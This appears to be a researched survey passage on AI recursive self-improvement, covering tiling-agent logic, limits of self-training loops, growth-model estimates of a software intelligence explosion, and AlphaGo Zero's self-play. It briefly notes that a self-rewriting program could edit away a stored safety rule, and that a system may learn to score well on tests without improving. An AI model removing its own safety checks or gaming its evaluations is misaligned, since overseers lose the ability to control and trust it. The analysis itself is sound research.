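One solution is for each agent to reason from stronger axioms than its successor. An agent that assumes Peano arithmetic, and that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, can approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. That successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so a chain that starts with ten such extra assumptions runs out of them after ten generations.

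Another approach is to change what the agent has to prove. *X* could accept *Y* if Peano arithmetic proves that *Y* accepts chocolate and accepts only programs that *X* would accept. *X* then accepts a copy of itself, since the copy has the same standards. But no successor can adopt a broader standard, such as accepting proofs from stronger axioms, even when those axioms are correct.

Agents can also give up certainty and reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to such agents. Armstrong did not show that they would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. Demski sketches some basic results about this preservation for agents that maximise expected utility. Limited computing power does not by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for provers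 with limited time and memory.

None of this prevents an AI from building a more capable successor. AI companies release new models without proving that they are better or safer. The obstacle matters most to people who want a guarantee that an AI's goals will survive many rounds of self-modification. Researchers studied tiling agents because they wanted such a guarantee.

### What a closed loop cannot gain

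A different kind of limit applies to models that learn from their own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model with output distribution *Q* and a successor, *R*, trained only to imitate it. With unlimited samples, the successor's average training loss is:

**loss = H(*Q*) + D(*Q*‖*R*)**

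H(*Q*), the entropy of the old model's output, measures how unpredictable that output is, and the successor cannot change it. D(*Q*‖*R*) measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero only when they are identical, so the best possible successor under this objective is an exact copy. If the old model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, an exact copy will too.

A copy trained on a finite number of samples also drifts. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, and show that training on *N* samples removes on average a fraction 1/*N* of it. If the other 30% of answers in the example are all the same wrong one, diversity starts at 0.42 and, with ten samples per generation, falls on average to about 0.15 after ten generations. Eventually only one answer remains. It is the right one with probability 70%, so the expected accuracy has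 not changed. Researchers have measured a related degradation, called model collapse, in real generative models.

This result covers only pure imitation. Suppose the model takes many samples and trains its successor only on the most common answer. The successor would almost always be right on the question above, but almost always wrong on a question the original model got right 30% of the time. Although no outside information has entered, the 70% limit no longer applies because the successor isn't imitating the whole distribution. Zenil and colleagues accept this kind of exception, and say that any such selection rule has to count as part of the learning system.

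External data also changes the result, and surprisingly little may be enough to keep the model accurate. In the simplest model, each generation mixes a share of a fixed outside distribution with the current model's output. If the outside share shrinks towards zero as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model still converges on the outside distribution. If it shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original discrepancy remains for ever. The result depends on the total correction over time, so a loop can consist almost entirely of synthetic data and still stay accurate. With finite samples, the number of samples must also grow fast enough to control random drift.

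External checks, such as the rules of chess, a proof checker or a timed run of a program, can also correct a model, although they are not training data. Zenil and colleagues do not count a loop that uses these checks as closed.

One illustration of the difference uses 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. A learner starts with eight true digits and adds one more in each of 14 rounds.

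| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true digit where the learner is least certain | 100% | 100% |

All three learners perfectly fitted the digits they had accepted, so agreement with their own records did not show which were improving. But the contrast was almost inevitable, since two learners received 14 extra facts and the other received none. The experiment also used small explicit programs, so it illustrates the argument more than it provides evidence about language models.

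A more general objection to self-improvement is that processing data cannot add information about the outside world. Zenil and colleagues agree, but they observe that computation can make existing information usable. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them takes computation. Some improvements to AI, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, likewise require computation rather than new information about the outside world.

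The paper's subtitle states that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis. That term means only that a system builds explicit programs, equations or other models and tests them, so a neural network that writes and runs code can qualify. According to the paper, some recent models, including Fable and Astra, already do some of this, though with limits. The theorem therefore does not apply to an AI laboratory whose agents run experiments.

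### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that a system needs a certain kind of self-knowledge before it can keep improving without help. The paper starts from John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that build other machines. He thought that a machine below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while one above it could build machines at least as complex as itself. His self-reproducing machine carried a description of itself, which it both copied and followed as instructions.

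Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. Zhang and colleagues use it to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and writes a modified successor. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture.

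They prove some narrower claims. A program of this type can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites. That includes every worse program, and the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it does not show that the program would improve. They also prove a converse. A system that can make any chosen edit to any part of itself, and still keep that ability, must contain a complete description of itself, provided that:

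- nothing outside the system supplies its code;
- the system computes the edits itself.

The conjecture goes well beyond this. A system can improve a lot without being able to make every possible edit, and it may not need a description of itself to improve its successors, just as human researchers build better AI without a blueprint of their own brains. Ordinary AI development also doesn't meet the condition about outside code, since an agent can open the training code and settings for its own model as files. Zhang and colleagues would say that such an agent still depends on external support. That may be a reason not to call it fully autonomous, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making a better model.

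They judge that current language models have only partial and unreliable self-knowledge, and present this as their reading of the evidence, not as something the theorem proves.

These results imply that if a program can rewrite all of its code, a safety rule stored there is not guaranteed to survive, because some sequence of edits removes it. The proof does not show that the program would make those edits, but a guarantee would need something outside the program that it cannot modify.

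### Improvement by trial and test

Zhang and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it performs above a given standard. No test can therefore be right about every rewrite, but engineers can still usefully test a particular one by running the old and new versions on the same thousand problems and keeping the one that does better. They will sometimes keep the worse version, but they can switch back if later tests reveal the mistake.

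In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had already built learners that judged changes to themselves by measured results. They could modify the way they modified themselves, and they periodically undid changes that had not led to faster gains in reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring past success does not prove that a change is optimal. In practice, developers have mostly gone back to measurement. Zhang and colleagues note that working systems with similar names, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on benchmarks or statistical estimates instead of proof.

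Testing also has limits, because a system may learn to score well on a test without getting better at the task, and some effects take a long time to appear. Schmidhuber points out that a machine that tried to measure a policy's value over its whole life would have no time left to use the policy. An AI company faces a milder version of this problem, because testing whether a new training method produces a better AI researcher may require a full training run and then months of research with the resulting model. These theorems do not determine how quickly a laboratory can improve its AI in this way, which depends on the time and computing power the tests require, the size of the gains and how fast the remaining problems get harder.

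## What growth models say about acceleration

Economists have long studied how far extra research effort can make up for ideas getting harder to find. Their standard model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, plays much the same role as Bostrom's formula with optimisation power and recalcitrance, but researchers can try to estimate its parameters from data.

### The growth equation

Let *S* be the level of AI software, which covers algorithms, training data, scaffolding and every other source of progress except more computing power. When *S* doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or it has made some other improvement that is worth as much. The equation is:

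**growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)**

*R* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β and λ are both 1, software that is twice as good needs twice as many researchers to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

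With human researchers, *R* rises only when the laboratory hires. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *S* also doubles the AI workforce, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *R* gives:

**growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(λ−β)**

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. Most writers use the ratio *r* = λ/β, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research so far doubles.

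Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−λ). With *r* = 1.5, that multiplier is 0.79, so the first three doublings take 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. Since software cannot become infinitely good, the equation must stop applying before then. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, growth of this kind usually slows long before the singularity and bends into an S-shaped curve. The equation does not indicate when that would happen.

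With *r* = 0.7, the multiplier is 1.35 and the doublings take 12, 16 and 22 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

### Adding experiments

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. A common way to include this is to make research input depend on labour, *L*, and experiment compute, *C*. If the two matter equally:

**_R_ = √(*L* × *C*)**

When AI supplies the labour and the chips stay fixed, *R* rises only as the square root of *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ/2−β), so growth accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2. With an *r* of 1.5, which gave explosive growth before, successive doublings now take 12, 13.5 and 15 months.

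| Assumptions | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.5, only labour matters | 12, 9.5, 7.6 | 4.4 years |
| *r* = 1, only labour matters | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| *r* = 1.5, labour and fixed compute matter equally | 12, 13.5, 15 | 18 years |
| *r* = 0.7, only labour matters | 12, 16, 22 | 53 years |

The possibility in the first row is the basis of the software intelligence explosion hypothesis, which says that AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving algorithms, even with a fixed stock of chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this is plausible once AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A loop that runs on software alone would not have to wait for new chip factories, which, as sceptics had often pointed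 out, take years to build.

### Whether AI labour can replace compute

The square-root formula lets labour make up for scarce compute without limit, though ever less efficiently. A hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research input tenfold, and a millionfold increase raises it a thousandfold. Many critics of the hypothesis think the limit is harder than this, because at some point the AI researchers would all be waiting for experiments to finish. A more general formula covers both views:

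**_R_ = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here *L* and *C* both start at 1. As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the square-root formula. If ρ is positive, labour replaces compute easily. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, research input cannot rise above 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level, even with unlimited labour. This ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, and 32 when ρ is −0.2. Tom Davidson uses −0.2 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. Once research input reached its ceiling, progress would slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

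The data do not settle the value of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies readily switch to whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, that suggests one can replace the other. But their two versions of the model gave different results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do.

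Better software reduces the compute needed to train a model of any given ability, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments of a given kind every year. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to *S*, both inputs grow together and the threshold for *r* returns to 1. But if an experiment is useful only when it is nearly as large as the leading model's training run, efficiency gains do not increase the number that can be run.

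Eth and Davidson think researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. They point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labour could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and shift effort to scaffolding and prompting, which need little compute. The history of the field also offers some support. The ratio of researchers to chips has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, whereas one should have if ρ were strongly negative. However, this argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less than the number of chips.

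Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Experiments are therefore an important input at present, but the estimate does not show how well a laboratory could manage with fewer of them if it had a thousand times as much labour to plan them.

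### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers look for a period in which software improved at a steady rate. In the growth equation, the rate is steady only if *R*^λ and *S*^β grow equally fast. This implies:

**_r_ = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research input**

One study of many classes of algorithm found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. Eth and Davidson compare this with the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, which was about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of 4, though they advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

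Most of the other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes both slowing and accelerating growth. The underlying data are also thin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that frequent measurements of software research over time are rare. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the evidence is weaker than the debate assumes. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, and counting a laboratory's own staff misses research done elsewhere.

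Eth and Davidson start from these figures and raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out gains from scaffolding and fine-tuning and do not fully reflect that software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips would no longer be growing.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) make similar adjustments one at a time. Their *r* already includes labour's share of research input, so their threshold for acceleration is 1, even though compute is fixed.

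| Adjustment | *r* after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

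The fifth row uses a measured ratio. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held the level of performance fixed. Several of the other adjustments rely heavily on judgement, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. In the fourth row, for instance, Davidson and Houlden reduce *r* by a quarter, arguing that extra chips have not increased the number of near-frontier experiments. But their model gives labour and compute equal weight. If useful experiments had multiplied as fast as researchers did, only half the progress should be credited to labour, and the value in the fourth row should fall to 2. The same later adjustments would then bring *r* to about 0.8, and software progress would slow.

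Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by spreading their probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.4 to 3.6. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is the basis for their estimate of a 60% chance of acceleration. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in the specific numbers. A reader of the online version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that its formal presentation could make crude guesses look like evidence.

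### A jump in speed and a loop that accelerates

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI takes over the research. They assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and that it never gets more chips. Besides *r*, the result depends mainly on two numbers.

The first is how much faster software progress becomes on the day of the switch. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster. Their average was 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software alone. The growth equation gives 15 when labour and compute are weighted equally and some allowance is made for duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden choose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

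The second is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸ operations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for a human brain over 30 years of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a ten-thousandfold gain. They then guess how much better than the brain a learning system could be, given better data and freedom from biological constraints. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements, which they describe as a massive remaining uncertainty.

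In the simulations, there is about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' progress. Most of the typical result comes from the initial jump in the speed of software progress. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that speed, one year would bring eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this would amount to four years of AI progress overall. The feedback loop adds little in the median case. With their middle values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and *r* falls below 1 after about eight doublings. By then, the pace is less than a fifth higher than it was just after the jump.

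A jump of this size would still matter a great deal to anyone trying to keep up with the technology, and it does not require *r* to exceed 1. Eth and Davidson argue that if *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took only a month, software could improve in the following year by roughly as much as leading AI systems now improve in a year from all sources, even though the loop was already slowing down.

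### Weak links

So far, AI has been able to do all the research. If it can do only some of the tasks, the rest limit the whole process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)**

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole process runs 5.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 10 times, the limit Thorstad described. Automating 99% of the work raises the limit to 100 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore makes far more difference than automating the first few, and a laboratory could automate most of its research without seeing a large acceleration.

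Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the economy in a 2026 paper that Cunningham quotes. He argues that automating intelligence speeds up growth, but that "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else, slow the process. Growth accelerates, in his view, only once the vast majority of weak links have been removed.

Weak links can also exist among the algorithms that AI is improving. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training still needs half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the other process accounts for most of the remaining compute. They expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources, as when it speeds up a working program, and less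 where verification takes many, as when it designs a new architecture.

They also separate the narrow capabilities that help AI design algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. An AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising training code without improving as quickly at work whose results are harder to check. Narrow progress could still spill over into broad capabilities. For example, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that lets models learn from much less data.

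### Several loops at once

Holding chips fixed simplifies the equations but leaves out that AI can help design better chips and that revenue from AI pays for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors model research as a network of sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. Growth across the whole network can accelerate even if each sector faces diminishing returns.

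Suppose there are two sectors, software and chips, and a 1% improvement in either one raises the flow of new improvements in that sector by 0.8% and in the other by 0.3%. If only one sector improved, its growth would slow, because the flow of improvements would rise by less than the stock. If both improve by 1%, however, each flow rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1, and in this example it is 1.1.

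A weak software loop therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but the pace of one that depended on chips and revenue would be limited by how quickly factories and power stations could be built and investors could provide money. Those inputs can also run short. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

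The same mathematics applies to laboratories that learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a scenario in which three laboratories sustain an accelerating loop by sharing improvements freely, though none could do so alone. The group goes from human-level AI to a much more advanced level in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in a scenario with secretive laboratories, even though the open group puts in 20% less research effort. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism suggests that measurements of a single company could miss a loop that runs across the industry.

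### Delays

An improvement helps with research only after developers have trained, tested and deployed the model that contains it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this delay in its model, where an extra gain in capability can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number in each development cycle. If the reproduction number is 1.1 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain needs at least 3.6 years to double. More researchers and chips speed up overall progress, but they cannot make the extra gain grow faster than this limit unless they also shorten the cycle.

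The paper's main scenarios all use a six-month cycle and differ only in the strength of the feedback. The interval between human-level AI and the more advanced level is 72 years with no feedback, 53 years with feedback too weak to sustain itself, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. The paper notes that its key parameters have no direct empirical estimates, so the scenarios show how sensitive the result is to those parameters, but not which scenario is likely.

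Eth and Davidson expect the training cycle to get shorter. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to finish training sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and the results hardly changed. But they did not include pauses for people to understand a new model or check its safety.

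### Where the loop stood in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On their model, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which corresponds to *r*. They estimate it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
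2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more index point.
3. The number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate this at 6.5.

The second quantity must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

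To see how close this is, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less and came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that AI made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. It is probably also an overestimate, because people tend to overstate such gains and because labour is only one part of research. But it is an average, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did.

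The margin is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But research inputs may be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, and it cannot show how far away that point was.

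Two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Estimates from the past

All these estimates of *r* come from data on human researchers, whose numbers grew while their abilities stayed much the same. A self-improving AI could increase both the number of workers and their ability. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of copies, but data on human staffing cannot show whether that conversion holds for an AI that is better at research than any person. Their model also leaves out the possibility that such an AI would find a new approach, or that the present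 one would stop working soon after AI took over the research.

The past was also a period of rapidly increasing compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version, algorithms help only as far as the available training compute can exploit them:

**capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T***

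Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* stops growing, capability rises with *A* until *A* equals *T* and then stays at *T*², no matter how good the algorithms become. A software intelligence explosion would soon stall. But the evidence has another possible explanation. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If chips became scarce, they might look for and find different algorithms.

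An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities better than more historical data could. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and then compare the teams' progress, perhaps with AI agents replacing some of the people to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. AI companies could also publish the share of their research budget they spend on running AI, which is needed for the calculation but is not publicly available.

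## Self-play in games as an early instance

The growth models rely on data about human researchers because there is little data on AI systems that speed up their own improvement. Board games are one of the few sources of such data. When a program that learns by playing against itself improves, it gets a stronger opponent and better games to learn from, which help it improve further.

Some writers call this recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay from June 2026, states that "AlphaZero showed RSI can work", using a loose definition in which a model attempts a task, gets feedback from its environment and learns from it. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* cites AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, to make Good's 1965 idea seem less far-fetched, and adds that self-improving computers already exist in narrow domains. DeepMind,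 which built both programs, described the same feedback without using the term. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says that the program "becomes its own teacher" and that each round of training raises the quality of the games in the next.

Self-play also supplies opponents of the right strength. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little about which moves had helped. In self-play both sides are equally good and improve together, so the examples progress from easy to hard without anyone arranging them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls this a natural curriculum.

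Arthur Samuel's checkers program, begun in the 1950s, learned partly by playing against itself, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon became an expert backgammon player in the same way in the early 1990s. TD stands for temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a program's evaluation of a position to agree better with its evaluations later in the game. But the feedback loop of self-play was not enough on its own to take a program very far. Most of these programs relied on board features that people had chosen by hand, and two that learned Go by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

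### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, and in March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Both versions had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its design.

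The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v* between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will win. Training then repeats these steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there.
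2. **Play.** The program counts how often the simulations tried each move and converts the counts into search probabilities, π. It uses these to choose its move.
3. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result, *z*, is 1 for positions where the winner was to move and −1 for the others.
4. **Train.** A training algorithm adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to π and *v* moves closer to *z*.
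5. **Repeat.** The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

During a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. *Q* is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried:

**_U_ = constant × *p* × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)**

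The network's opinion therefore matters most at the start of a search. As the visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and *Q* takes over.

The training algorithm minimises this loss:

**loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²**

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. The third penalises large weights, θ, to help keep the network from memorising its examples.

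Suppose a position has three legal moves:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits during search | Search probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 80 | 0.05 |

The network gave A a higher probability than B, but the search found that B led to better positions. The second term of the loss is 1.10, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search. If the network had also rated the position slightly favourable, with a *v* of 0.2, and the player had gone on to lose, the first term would be 1.44. After training, the network is more likely to suggest B in similar positions, so the next search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

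AlphaGo Zero avoids the limit that Zenil and colleagues describe for models trained only to imitate their own output, because its network imitates its own moves after a search has corrected them and learns who won from the rules of Go. At the end of the longest training run, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. Since 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, that gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search.

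AlphaGo Zero also had a test for accepting changes. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

### Results against earlier programs

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting player won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

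| Version | Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's algorithm | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to favor some previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

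*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero updated one network continually and dropped the 55% test. It also stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry.

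| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Final 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

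These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. In chess, that works out to more than 1,300 games a second.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to believe that accumulated knowledge, and components from many specialised firms, would prevent any one project from pulling far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries and played better without it, and a single laboratory had built it from a few simple parts. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than humans.

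Yudkowsky attributed the progress to people improving and simplifying the architecture, not to recursive self-improvement, and concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He accepted that the program was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, which makes self-play possible.

Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that were superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but he saw no reason to think it was the last tool anyone would need. In his experience, most software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the details of the combination matter more than the basic design. He thought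 the complexity of broadly capable systems would be better evidence.

AlphaZero strengthened Yudkowsky's point about general methods, since nearly the same settings worked for three games. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and all three are two-player games with exact rules, so the result was little evidence against Hanson's objection about breadth. Today's language models can do a much wider range of tasks. Their relatively uniform architecture fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's, but they learn from a vast amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

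A simple method may help one laboratory get ahead, but it is also easier to copy, which makes the lead harder to keep. Yudkowsky thought other groups could not quickly reproduce AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. By 2026, researchers had trained a Go program from random play to roughly the level of AlphaGo in five months on seven graphics chips.

### The four questions applied to self-play

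AlphaGo Zero was only partly responsible for its own improvement. It generated all its training games, and the whole process ran without human intervention, but a fixed algorithm converted the games into new weights, so the program did not decide how to change itself.

The change lasted because the new weights carried over into later games. The 55% test made it unlikely that a worse network would take over producing the training data.

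Each improvement to the network made further improvement possible because the improved network guided later searches. If the first, random network had continued to guide the search, later networks could have learned only what that weak search could find. Some researchers had trained an Atari-playing network in roughly this way. Their search never used the trained network, so improvements to the network could not improve the search.

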